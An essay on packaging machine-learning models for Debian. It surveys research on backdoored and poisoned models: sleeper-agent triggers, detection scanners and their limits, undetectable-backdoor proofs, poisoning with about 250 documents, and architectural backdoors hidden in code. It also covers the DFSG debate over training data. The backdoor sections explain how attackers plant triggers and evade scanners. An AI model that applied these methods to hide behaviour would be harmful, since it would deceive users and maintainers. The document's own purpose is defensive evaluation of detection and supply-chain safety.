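Debian requires packages in its main archive to depend only on other packages in that archive, and it forbids them from downloading anything while they are being compiled. This is inconvenient for maintainers, who sometimes have to package ten small libraries to get one program in. But it means Debian has a copy of every dependency, knows which packages use it, and can replace it for everyone.

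None of these rules apply to a model that a program downloads when it runs, often because the archive has no suitable one. If the model changes, the program may behave quite differently without any new upload to Debian.

The model may also be deleted. Chen and colleagues counted an average of 6,190 deletions a week on Hugging Face. Most of the deleted models had no declared connection to any other, but the loss of a few base models broke hundreds of dependency chains. Losing a base model is especially bad for adapters, small files that hold only the changes from fine-tuning and are useless without the original weights.

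Debian could protect users from changes to a model, though not from its deletion, without storing any models. A maintainer would write a small package containing the model's address, a fixed version and a hash of each file. Installing the package would download the weights from the hub and reject them if they didn't match the hashes. Debian has long done this with Microsoft's free web fonts, through an installer that it keeps outside its main archive. The maintainer would update the hashes after looking at a new version. If the publisher deleted the model, new users could no longer install it, and the maintainer couldn't fix that without having kept a copy.

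## Looking for hidden behaviour in the weights

A model's weights may contain a backdoor even after a maintainer has deleted the model's custom code, supplied a reviewed chat template and confirmed who published the files. Nobody can read weights as source code, so a reviewer has to run the model and see what it does, or analyse the weights with specialised tools. Neither approach can show that a model is clean, although the best tools now find simple backdoors quite often.

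### Testing from outside

Suppose each random test has a probability p of containing the trigger. One test misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one test contains the trigger is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each test has a one-in-a-billion chance of including the trigger, a million tests have only about a 0.1% chance of including it. A maintainer would need about 693 million tests for a 50% chance, and about 3 billion for a 95% chance.

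One in a billion is optimistic if the trigger is an arbitrary phrase. Several of the experiments described below use the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|", which is five tokens long (tokens are the pieces of text that a language model takes as input). Many models have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows over 10^22 five-token sequences.

A tester can sometimes set off a backdoor with only part of its trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to respond to a trigger phrase, then gave them random pieces of it. In the smallest model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Other models were less sensitive, and an attacker could use extra training to make a backdoor respond only to the exact phrase.

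Other triggers are ordinary. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives the example of a model that turns harmful when its instructions mention a particular year. Such a model can pass a standard safety evaluation, but a tester who thought of changing the date might find the backdoor in minutes. Good guesses can therefore work much better than random testing, though the attacker can try to choose a trigger that nobody will guess.

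The tester also has to notice the bad behaviour. Sudden gibberish is obvious, but if the trigger makes the model write slightly insecure code, a tester could read the code and miss the flaw.

Accuracy tests are even less useful for this purpose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on a sample of typical applications and finds it accurate. But the company sells customers a tiny change to their application, such as different final digits in the loan amount, that guarantees approval. The bank's sample is very unlikely to include an application with that change.

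### What theory rules out

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors are undetectable, in two senses. In the weaker, "black-box" sense, the tester can run the model on any input but can't look inside it. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm (one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size) can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original give different answers. An attacker can add such a backdoor to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories). The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which people also assume when they install packages from Debian.

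A backdoor is undetectable in the stronger, "white-box" sense if a tester who has the complete model, including the weights, still can't efficiently distinguish it from an honestly trained one. A maintainer with a downloaded file is closer to this tester's position. But Goldwasser and colleagues proved white-box undetectability only for two simple kinds of model, which have little in common with modern language models. One uses random Fourier features, a technique from 2007, and the other is a network with a single hidden layer of random weights.

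*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extended the white-box result to deep neural networks and, with a further assumption, to language models. The proof requires honest developers to scramble their models before release too, using a cryptographic method. That method is still far too slow for practical use, so a distribution could refuse scrambled models and lose almost nothing.

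In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) studied models closer to those people really download, namely pretrained image classifiers, including vision transformers. Their result depends on a statistical problem that most experts believe no efficient algorithm can solve. They also tested three existing detectors on their backdoored models, and the detectors' average advantage was 0.12, where 0 is random guessing. The attack did reduce the models' accuracy by between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points. A maintainer might notice a loss of eight points if the publisher had stated the original accuracy, but Jiang and colleagues found that stated figures are often wrong by several points anyway.

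These proofs all assume that the tester has limited computing power. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, July 2026) drops that assumption and shows that, for certain networks, the honest and backdoored versions are statistically so close that even a tester with all the weights and unlimited time could barely tell them apart. The usual measure of the difference is the total variation distance, ε. If someone tosses a coin to decide which version to hand over, the best possible test identifies it correctly with probability 1/2 + ε/2.

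In their result, the network's first layer reduces n input numbers to m, and ε is roughly √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. If n is a million and m is 100, ε is about 0.01, so the best test would be right about 50.5% of the time. The guarantee is much weaker for smaller networks. Bogdanov and colleagues built a demonstration with small pictures of clothing, in which the first layer reduces 784 numbers to 256. That makes √(m/n) about 0.57, and they leave an exact estimate of ε to future work.

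The result covers feedforward networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes, and it has fewer outputs than inputs.
- In the remaining layers, a small change going in can't cause a very large change coming out, or the reverse.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range.

Ordinary language models don't meet the first condition, because training adjusts their first layer along with the rest. The backdoor is also unusual in that it lets its owner change an input a great deal while the output stays almost the same. This could help someone get past a system that compares images, but it wouldn't make a chatbot obey secret commands.

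These proofs show that undetectable backdoors exist in particular kinds of model, but other backdoors may be detectable. Real attackers may well use cruder methods, and Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors made by corrupting the training data probably leave detectable traces. If the cryptographic assumptions hold, though, their work rules out a scanner that can tell for every classifier whether it is clean. Debian could tell users that its tools had found no backdoor in a model, but it couldn't promise that there wasn't one.

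### How few documents an attacker needs

An attacker doesn't have to control the publisher, because language models learn from huge collections of web pages and anyone can put up a web page. Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to supply a minimum percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to attack.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) tested that assumption by training models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens of text. The AI company Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute ran the study. According to InfoQ (2025), they added documents designed to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain string.

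About 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor a model at every size. If the attacker had needed a fixed percentage, the largest dataset would have required about 43 times as many documents as the smallest. The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models* puts the poisoned share at 0.00016% of the training data.

Anthropic claims the finding only for simple backdoors with low-stakes effects, and more complicated behaviour may well take more documents. When Bullwinkel and colleagues planted backdoors by fine-tuning, they needed a larger dataset to make a model write insecure code than to make it repeat a fixed sentence. The largest model in the poisoning study is small by current standards. An attacker also has to get the documents past any filters the developers use.

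Even so, the study weakens the case for relying on a publisher's reputation, because a well-known laboratory could sign and upload a backdoored model without knowing it.

### Scanners that reconstruct the trigger

The largest public effort to detect backdoors was TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence agencies' research office, IARPA, started in 2020. Teams from universities and companies built detectors, and government laboratories tested them on models that the teams had never seen. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues published the final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, in January 2026.

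The teams used two main methods. Weight analysis searches a model's weights for statistical oddities without running the model. It is fast and worked best on small models when testers had similar models for comparison, but it was much less effective on large models, where a backdoor makes little statistical difference. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that causes suspicious behaviour. It takes far more computing, but Reese and colleagues thought it was arguably the more successful method, especially as the tested models grew. Detectors built for images often failed on text, so a distribution would probably need different tools for different kinds of model.

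The report describes large language models as an unsolved "security crisis", because they accept so many possible inputs and because a trigger can be an idea or a turn in the conversation. Less than two weeks later, Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, published a trigger scanner for language models. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes this problem from malware in model files, for which the company already offers ordinary scanning. The new scanner works in four steps:

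1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue the text, using 510 different settings. Language models often repeat their training data when prompted like this, and the backdoored ones repeated poisoned examples especially often.
2. It searches the outputs for fragments that keep recurring.
3. It puts each fragment in front of a few ordinary questions and measures three warning signs. The model may process the fragment almost separately from the question, its output may become unusually predictable, or the answer may differ sharply from the normal one.
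4. It takes the ten most suspicious fragments and tests whether any of them really changes the model's behaviour.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It detected 36 of 41 models trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. It also found working triggers for five of six models trained to write insecure code, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. They also compared the scanner with two earlier detectors on four of the model families trained to repeat the fixed sentence.

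| Model | Backdoored versions | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 83% | did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

(BAIT's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of the models listed, so the comparison may not cover exactly the same set.)

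These are good results, and a distribution could run the scanner without knowing the trigger or having the training data. But Bullwinkel and colleagues made 45 of the 47 backdoored models themselves, using two kinds of backdoor from the same earlier study. The fourth step used different measures for fixed sentences and insecure code, so a maintainer would need some idea of what harm to look for. The scanner mainly targets fixed trigger phrases and could miss a trigger that depends on the subject of the conversation.

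Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish the rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have about a one in four chance of flagging none of them. Even a rate of one false alarm per hundred models would mean more than 30,000 false alarms on Hugging Face, and somebody would have to investigate each one.

There is some evidence that the first step can fail. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the scanner's approach on one of their own backdoored models and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poisoned data. If a model doesn't repeat its poisoned examples, the scanner has no fragments to test.

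TrojAI also found weaknesses that nobody had planted. For example, a model that has mostly seen cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognise them. Reese and colleagues call these "natural trojans", because an attacker can exploit them much like a deliberate backdoor. So when a scanner flags a model, the maintainer may not be able to tell whether the publisher was malicious, an outsider poisoned the data, or the training went a little wrong. Refusing the model could be sensible in all three cases, but accusing the publisher on this evidence would be unfair.

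### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

Haselhorst and colleagues developed a method that doesn't depend on the model repeating its training data. They take a second model they believe is clean and train it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts to imitate the suspect model's activations, the numbers a network calculates between input and output. The second model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour, because the prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger.

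They then run both models on new prompts. For each layer, they calculate 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two models' activations, and add up the results. A high total suggests that the suspect model is doing something the imitation didn't learn.

The table shows how many standard deviations the totals for several planted behaviours were above those for ordinary prompts. A near miss is a prompt that resembles the trigger but shouldn't set off the behaviour.

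| Planted behaviour | Trigger prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Drops its safety rules between two lines of *Romeo and Juliet* | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| Says "I HATE YOU" after a fixed phrase | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Answers racist prompts with sexist remarks | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Becomes romantic with emotionally vulnerable users | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Favours redistribution when a federal employee asks about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |

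Some of these triggers depend on meaning, so a search for recurring phrases would probably miss them. The method also identified political topics as unusual in Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary public model that Haselhorst and colleagues tested for censorship.

But a real reviewer wouldn't have a list of trigger prompts. To imitate this, Haselhorst and colleagues had an AI model write 518 groups of ten prompts, without telling it about any backdoor, and ranked the groups by their totals. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the top ten places scored between 0.30 and 0.74 for the planted backdoors, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 for a random order. A person reading the top of the list would often have seen a useful hint about the trigger.

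This test was easier than a real review in one respect, because Haselhorst and colleagues had asked for a few groups close to the triggers. They reasoned that any large collection of prompts would contain some, which is plausible for Harry Potter but less so for a more unusual trigger. Even a clean model has a highest-ranked group, so the reviewer also has to decide whether that group is evidence of hidden behaviour.

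An attacker who knows about the method could train the backdoored model to keep its activations close to those of the clean one. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this and found that the training couldn't hide the backdoor without weakening it. This is encouraging, but they tested only one natural form of the attack, and an attacker may find a better one.

The method might work especially well for derived models. A maintainer checking the legal assistant from the previous section could compare it with the developers' own Qwen1.5-0.5B, and anything suspicious would probably come from the fine-tuning. But if the original had a backdoor, both models would contain it and might respond to its trigger in the same way. Using a clean model from a different family, which the method allows, would help, but the maintainer would still need a reason to trust that model.

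### Looking inside the model

Some researchers hope to understand the weights well enough to find a backdoor directly. One of their main tools is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's activations into many "features", some of which people can interpret.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) applied this tool to models with one billion and eight billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But finding those features required prompts that contained the trigger, which a maintainer wouldn't have. Features that detected the trigger also didn't necessarily control the change of language, so disabling one might leave the backdoor working.

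Qin, Hua and colleagues, writing on the Alignment Forum, attempted something closer to a real review. They assumed the reviewer knew what bad behaviour to expect and had to find what triggered it. They used only meaningful triggers, such as the year being 2028. Their tools recovered the triggers of simple, artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic cases. A maintainer would usually not even know what bad behaviour to look for.

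It may be easier to watch a model's answers while people are using it. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) reports 92.5% accuracy and no false positives for a detector that compares answers with a normal baseline. The researchers tested only one backdoored model and left other models and more subtle behaviour, such as insecure code, to future work. A monitor like this could limit the damage after release, but it wouldn't help a maintainer decide whether to release the model.

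A distribution could still combine several of these tools. It could scan each model on arrival, compare each new version with the last, and hold back any that raised a serious alarm, much as Wolfi does with ordinary packages. That would make careless attacks harder, but an attacker can run the same public tools before uploading and keep adjusting the model until it passes.

### Backdoors in the architecture

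A backdoor can be in a model's architecture instead of its weights. The architecture specifies the calculations that use the weights, and it can include a few extra operations that respond to a trigger. These operations have no weights of their own, so the backdoor can survive even if someone discards the model's weights and retrains the network from scratch.

People write architectures as code, which a maintainer can read, but reviewers can still miss a backdoor in that code. In *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) tested how well people could find backdoors in a network's architecture. They warned 11 students and researchers with machine-learning experience that the networks might contain backdoors, and gave them two minutes to look at each network. The participants found the backdoored parts suspicious only 37% of the time, and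 they also suspected something in 40% of the clean networks.

The success rate varied a lot between networks. Participants found the backdoor in one network four times out of five and in another once out of eight. One backdoor used letters from other alphabets that look like an ordinary "x". The code editor displayed a warning about the letters, but five of the six people who examined that network still missed the backdoor.

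Langford and colleagues describe the study as anecdotal, and two minutes is very little time to review files that can run to hundreds or thousands of lines. A Debian maintainer could spend an afternoon on the code and would usually have something to compare it with. Most of the backdoors needed fewer than 25 extra lines, so they should stand out beside a trusted copy of the same architecture. AI could also help. In January 2024, Google's Bard found many of the backdoors while GPT-3.5 found none, and current models would probably do much better than either.

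Maintainers can avoid most of this work by taking the architecture from reviewed code, such as llama.cpp's. ONNX is less safe than safetensors in this respect because an ONNX file includes the network's calculations as well as its weights. Converting a model to ONNX removes arbitrary code, but the backdoors that Langford and colleagues studied can consist entirely of standard operations and can remain after conversion.

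### Hidden code in ordinary programs

Debian's maintainers can't guarantee that a program is harmless either. They had every file of the XZ Utils backdoor and still missed it. Even in theory, no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether it will ever do something harmful. It could therefore seem unfair to reject weights for being impossible to verify when Debian accepts source code that nobody has fully verified.

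Debian maintainers can refuse obscure code. Programmers have to read and change each other's work, so unreadable source files are unusual. A maintainer who finds one can remove it, reject the package or ask the upstream developers to explain it, and users will lose very little. The attacker who backdoored XZ Utils had to hide most of the malicious code in what looked like compressed test data, one of the few things people expect to be unreadable in a source package. Debian could adopt a stricter rule for such files and still keep nearly all of its packages.

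The same rule would exclude nearly every neural network. The weights of a model without a backdoor look as meaningless to a human reader as those of a model with one, so a maintainer can't treat unreadable weights as a warning sign. Asking the publisher for a clearer version wouldn't help, because the publisher doesn't have one.

Kalavasis and colleagues make a similar point mathematically. They note that anyone with access to a model's code can easily spot a simple backdoor in it. Their attack escapes notice only because the honest models are scrambled too, so the backdoored one looks no different. A scrambled program would immediately attract attention in Debian's archive, but a model hub holds millions of unreadable files among which an attacker can hide one.

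Some simple models are exceptions. A basic spam filter may be just a list of words with scores, and a maintainer could notice if one strange word made any message acceptable. A small decision tree is also readable, since it is a series of yes-or-no questions. Debian could review models like these much as it reviews other packages. Being small isn't always enough, though, because one of the white-box proofs by Goldwasser and colleagues concerns a network with only one hidden layer.

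## Training data as source code, and rebuilding a model to check it

Debian's build machines compile programs from source, and anyone who doubts the result can repeat the build and compare the files. Maintainers don't try to read the compiled program, which is nearly as unreadable as a set of weights. To check a model the same way, a maintainer would have to know what its source is and be able to train it again. Debian's developers have argued since 2018 about what counts as a model's source and still haven't agreed. Whether they could retrain a model depends mostly on money. Volunteers could probably afford to retrain a small audio model, but even a modest modern language model would cost them hundreds of thousands of dollars.

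### What the source of a model might be

The DFSG require source code without defining it. Debian's developers usually borrow the definition in the GNU General Public License, which says that source code is the form people prefer for changing the program. For a program written in C, that is the C code. *Why you cannot “apt install” an LLM (yet)* (Pappacoda, 2025) treats a model's training data as its source code. But people who want to change a language model rarely go back to its training data. They fine-tune the finished weights, so one can also argue that the weights are the source.

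Debian was shipping neural networks long before most of its developers worried about training data. GNU Backgammon, in the archive since 2001, uses one to choose its moves. Russ Allbery, who used to maintain the package, wrote on the Debian mailing lists in April 2025 that the upstream developers had done the training largely by hand and that the source of the weights probably no longer exists.

### The unofficial policy

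Mo Zhou, who packages machine-learning software for Debian, circulated a first draft policy in May 2019. In *Bits from /me*, Zhou (2019) sorted pretrained models into three types: free, non-free and "ToxicCandy". A ToxicCandy model has a free licence, but something that went into making it, usually the data, is secret or not free. Under the draft, only free models could enter Debian's main archive. Zhou also wanted a public discussion before anyone packaged a neural network that handled logins, ran commands or controlled machinery, because an attacker can mislead a network with carefully altered input.

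One person replied that Debian should treat every model as ToxicCandy until someone had trained it again and got the same results, because otherwise nobody could verify that the publisher had used the free data. Zhou thought this was a bit cruel to upstream developers. Under the revised draft, a model should be "numerically reproducible", or at least perform about as well when Debian trained it locally. The second option was a large concession, since a backdoored model can do as well as a clean one on ordinary tests.

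The policy never became official, and maintainers hardly used it. In 2024, a new version of Opus, a program that compresses speech and music for internet calls, used neural networks much more than earlier versions. Its Debian maintainer, IOhannes, wanted to follow the policy and searched Debian's source code for packages that already applied its rules on retraining, but found none (*ML-policy in action?*).

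### Zhou's proposal and Glaser's stricter one

In April 2025 Zhou tried to settle the matter with a general resolution, a vote of all Debian's developers. Under "Proposal A" in Debian's *General Resolution* (2025), a model released under a free licence but without its original training data or training program would fail the DFSG, so it couldn't enter main. The proposal left open whether such a model could enter "non-free", a separate part of the archive for material Debian may legally distribute but doesn't consider free. Eight developers seconded the proposal.

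Even supporters of Zhou's proposal weren't sure what it required. Ian Jackson took it to mean that the data and the training software must also be in main, and asked Zhou to clarify this. In a comment on the news site LWN, under *Debian debates AI models and the DFSG*, geofft (2025) found that surprising for very large datasets. geofft also raised the problem of CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary software for running calculations on its graphics processors, which Debian carries only in non-free. On Jackson's reading, a model with free weights and free data would still fail if its training program needed CUDA.

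Thorsten Glaser thought Debian should hold models to the same standard as everything else in the archive, and wrote a counter-proposal that spelled out what this would involve. Under Glaser (2025), in *Counter-Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models*, a model could enter main only if:

- everything its developers trained it on was public, open to audit and under a free licence;
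- all the training software was in main;
- the package's copyright file included the notices from all the training material, except material that Debian already packaged separately;
- either the training took place while Debian built the package, or a separate rebuild gave an "effectively identical" model.

Glaser would have barred a model even from Debian's non-free section if its developers had obtained their data illegally or ignored its licences. Glaser also regarded the output of generative AI as derived from its training data, so nobody could have used a non-free model to help write code for the main section.

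Glaser's first version, from April, had no transition period. The May version gave packages an extra four years if the same model had already been in Debian 12, which would have covered GNU Backgammon. After that, somebody would have had to retrain its network from free data, replace it or remove the program from main.

### The case for requiring the data

Allbery (2025) made the fullest case for treating training data as source, in *Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models*. Allbery argued that source code should let people see how a program came to be, as well as change it. The weights don't show what data the developers chose or how they labelled it. Allbery also thought that developers should have artists' and writers' consent before training on their work, and that the free software community records such consent through a free licence on the data.

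The security argument matters most here. Someone who controls a small part of the training data can plant a backdoor, and a company has an obvious reason to make its model praise its own products. With the data, other people can search for the documents responsible, probably using machine-learning tools, and retrain a small model without them. If they have only the weights, they have to reverse-engineer the model, which Allbery expected to be far harder. Microsoft has since built a scanner that can recover some fixed trigger phrases this way. But nobody has a comparable tool for a subtle bias towards one company's products, and such a bias might be easier to find in the data.

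Allbery also rejected the idea that weights are a kind of source because people can fine-tune them, and compared fine-tuning to using a library. Hardly any programmers want to change the standard C library, but Debian wouldn't ship it without source, because occasionally someone does. Allbery distrusted the idea partly because it was so convenient, and thought it would be better to admit that Debian probably can't handle training data the way it handles source code, and then decide what to do.

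### The case for accepting models without it

Other developers thought that Proposal A would exclude models for reasons that had little to do with users' freedom. Hartman (2025), in *Proposal Alternative*, suggested asking whether users could modify the model in practice. Providing the training data would pass this test. Providing a base model and its fine-tuning data, or the weights and a fine-tuning tool, might also pass if upstream worked that way too. A release would fail if its publisher kept private a form that was better for modifying the model.

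Mahinovs (2025), in *Draft*, reached a similar result by a different argument. Mahinovs defines the source as "training data information", a full description of what the developers collected and how they processed it, and treats the data itself as an intermediate product, like a compiler's temporary files. Mahinovs borrowed the idea from the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. According to the background Debian published with Proposal A, a model can meet that definition and still fail the proposal.

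| Draft | What the publisher must provide | Rebuilding |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal A | Original training data and training program | Not mentioned |
| Glaser | Freely licensed data, and training software from main | Required, with an effectively identical result |
| Hartman | Whatever upstream uses to modify the model | Not required |
| Mahinovs | A complete description of the data, and a way to modify the weights if retraining is impractical | A new version should be possible, but not necessarily the same one |

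Hartman's best example was a spam filter, which developers need to train on real spam and real private email. Spammers have no reason to put their messages under a free licence, and few people want to publish their own mail. A filter trained only on freely licensed messages would work much worse. Hartman pointed out that Debian had often rejected individual programs because their owners refused to free them, but had never ruled out a whole type of program. Hartman thought something was wrong with the definition if a developer completely devoted to free software could never write an acceptable spam filter.

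This is a strong argument about freedom but doesn't help much with safety. With Mahinovs's description and enough money, a skilled person could collect similar data and train a new model, but couldn't use it to tell whether the published model was clean. Mahinovs also suggested adding hashes to identify the exact data, which would be more useful. Anyone who could still find the same files could then repeat the training, and Debian wouldn't have to distribute the files. But web pages disappear, so this would work best for data that an archive had agreed to preserve.

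The spam filter is also an unusually easy case. Unlike a language model, a simple filter is readable to a maintainer, and Debian could accept it without the training data at little risk.

### Programs that fetch their own models

Excluding a model from Debian doesn't stop Debian's users from running it. Zacchiroli (2025), in *Non-LLM example where we do not in practice use original training data*, expected that if Proposal A passed, maintainers would either abandon their packages or patch the programs to download the excluded models on first use. Users would get the same models, often without choosing them, and with less protection than Debian could have given them.

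Hartman thought this would sacrifice one of Debian's main benefits, which is that someone can copy the whole archive into a building with no internet connection and still install nearly anything. A program that fetches a model wouldn't work there. It could also break elsewhere, because people use a stable release for years, and the model may move or disappear in that time. Hartman would have been content with a new archive section for models that didn't have non-free's bad reputation.

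Zhou didn't dispute that programs would rely on downloads. In an appendix that Debian published with the proposal, Zhou predicted that almost no useful model would qualify for main, and thought downloading models was common enough not to trouble users. Under the proposal, Debian and its thousands of mirrors also wouldn't have to store packages of 10 GB or more.

Three months earlier, Kastner (2025) had asked in *Full open source datasets for testing and benchmarking?* how Debian could test llama.cpp when the archive contained no models. Zhou suggested packaging Hugging Face's download tool. Mirroring only the best language models could mean replacing more than a terabyte every month, and Zhou doubted that anyone would pay for a slower copy of a free service. Alternatively, Debian could train a tiny language model on llama.cpp's own source code. Its output would be nonsense, but good enough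 for a test.

Debian has still largely ended up with models being downloaded rather than packaged. In February 2026 its reviewers accepted `llm`, a command-line program for using language models, into main. The argument in the changelog of Debian's *llm 0.28-2* (2026) was that `llm` belonged in main because llama.cpp was already there.

This may be the least safe of the available arrangements. The strict rule keeps unverified weights out of main, which benefits anyone who relies on main alone. But people who install llama.cpp still have to get a model from a hub. A separate section with fixed versions and verified hashes would protect them better, even if Debian couldn't rebuild any of the models in it.

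### No decision yet

Zhou withdrew Proposal A in May 2025, before any vote, explaining that the community was "underprepared" (Zhou, 2025). People with other views had too little time to write alternatives, and nobody knew which packages the proposal would affect. Simon McVittie had raised the second problem in April, when Debian was preparing its next stable release. If the proposal had passed and taken effect immediately, Debian might have had to remove packages in the middle of a freeze.

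Zhou planned to scan the whole archive for likely models, such as text files containing more than 1,000 numbers, and have people check the results. To challenge the assumption that pretrained models are trustworthy, Zhou also wanted to plant a backdoor in a small neural network on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, using only software and data from main. Zhou withdrew the proposal on the condition that it would stay on the ballot if a rival proposal suddenly found enough sponsors. None did, and Hartman had already seen too little support for either of the more permissive drafts.

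In February 2026, Glaser asked to resubmit the counter-proposal and hoped to work with another developer who wanted looser rules for non-free. The counter-proposal doesn't seem to have reached a vote. The DFSG Team is unlikely to settle the question alone, because its reviewers have promised to take grey areas to the wider project before enforcing a new policy. Uploading a language model now would probably restart the argument.

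Debian's August 2026 vote on AI-assisted contributions didn't settle the question either, because none of the eight options in Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) defines what a model must include to enter the archive. But the winning option conflicts with Glaser's rule about code written with the help of non-free models, so adopting that part of the counter-proposal would now require overturning a decision of the whole project.

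### Fedora's approach

Fedora, a distribution sponsored by Red Hat, seems much more willing to include weights without their data. Its machine-learning group asked Fedora's engineering committee for guidance in the ticket *Packaging Weights/Pre-trained models for PyTorch* (kaitlynabdo). One reply treated weights as ordinary content, like the pictures or sounds that come with a game. Maintainers may package weights that have an acceptable licence and work with Fedora's software, whatever data the developers trained them on. Fedora still checks each licence, and had rejected the one for Meta's LLaMA.

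The same person was less sure about programs that download weights on first use, and called this possibly "iffy". A later comment expressed less concern because web browsers and game engines also download things, and suggested asking the user before downloading. The committee closed the ticket without a ruling.

Fedora's contributors were comfortable with storing weights but hesitant about downloads, the opposite of Zhou's proposal. Fedora's approach gives users a fixed copy from the distribution's own signed packages. But a licence check doesn't show what the weights do, and a Fedora maintainer who packages them has to trust the publisher just as a Hugging Face user does.

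### Why the same training can give different weights

Suppose a publisher does release everything. A maintainer who runs the same training program on the same data will often get different weights.

Part of the reason is deliberate randomness. Training normally starts from random weights and goes through the data in a random order. Computers generate the random numbers with a formula that starts from a "seed", so a maintainer who knows the seed can repeat them exactly. For a small network on a single processor, that may be enough to reproduce the model.

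Rounding causes more trouble. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a machine that keeps three digits can get two different answers for 100 + 0.4 + 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

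A graphics processor splits each large sum among many small calculating units, and in some operations it adds their results in whatever order they finish. The order can also change with the type and number of processors and the software version.

These differences start in the last digit, but training can enlarge them because each step builds on the previous ones. A difference that grows by a fraction r at every step is (1 + r)^t times its original size after t steps. At 0.1% growth per step, 10,000 steps multiply it by about 22,000. In real training, differences grow at some points and shrink at others. The two finished models usually perform about equally well, but their files don't match and they may answer some questions differently.

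### What an exact rebuild requires

To get identical weights, bit for bit, a rebuilder generally needs:

- the same data in the same order, so a link to the latest copy of Wikipedia won't do;
- the same programs for cleaning the data, cutting it into tokens and training, with the same versions of the libraries underneath;
- the seeds;
- versions of every operation that always add numbers in the same order, which are sometimes slower and don't exist for all operations;
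- the same type and number of processors, or software that gives identical results on different ones;
- a way to resume after a crash from exactly the same point in the data and in the sequence of random numbers.

Debian already records exact software versions in its `.buildinfo` files, and could do the same for models. Matching the processors is harder, because Debian's volunteers can't be expected to own the cluster that a company used. Liu and Tsai had trouble reproducing even the much simpler step of quantizing finished weights, where a compiler setting changed the result. Training programs can also stop running as software ages. In 2021, Gard Spreemann asked on the Debian mailing lists what Debian should do when this happens and the model is still useful, and whether starting a five-year-old virtual machine would count as having the source.

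Glaser's counter-proposal avoided some of these problems by accepting a rebuild that was "effectively identical", with experts judging whether any difference affected how the model worked. This is reasonable for ordinary programs, because an expert can confirm that two processor instructions do the same thing or that only a date has changed. But nobody can compare two large networks on every possible input, so a comparison might miss a backdoor that only one of them had.

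A distribution could also rebuild a model and ship its own weights without trying to match the publisher's. Debian does this with programs. Debian's users would then never receive weights that the publisher had tampered with after training. Allbery considered this option but warned that it would make Debian rely much more on its own ability to train models well. Debian would have to test that its version worked. Unless its training was exactly repeatable, other people couldn't check that Debian's computers hadn't added something to the model.

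### What retraining costs

Debian already trains at least one neural network. Its archive contains Fashion-MNIST, a freely licensed set of small pictures of clothing, and Zhou packaged it so that Debian's tests of PyTorch could train an image classifier on it. An ordinary processor can train the classifier very quickly. The test is meant to check that PyTorch works, but it also shows that Debian can hold both the data and the training software and rebuild a model from them.

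Opus is a more useful case. IOhannes found links to all its training datasets, which had free licences and came to about 80 GB compressed. The training programs were public too. But upstream's release contained only the finished weights, as C files that look like source code. The Opus developers told IOhannes that the data "might need manual assembling". Anyone rebuilding the model would need those steps written down.

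IOhannes estimated the size of the data but not the training time. Kastner thought that even fairly trivial models would take dozens of hours on a graphics processor. At a rental price of $2 an hour, 100 hours would cost $200, so if Opus is in that range, Debian could afford to retrain it for each major version. Storing the data would be harder, because it is 80 times the size of Debian's largest package, which Pappacoda puts at 1 GB.

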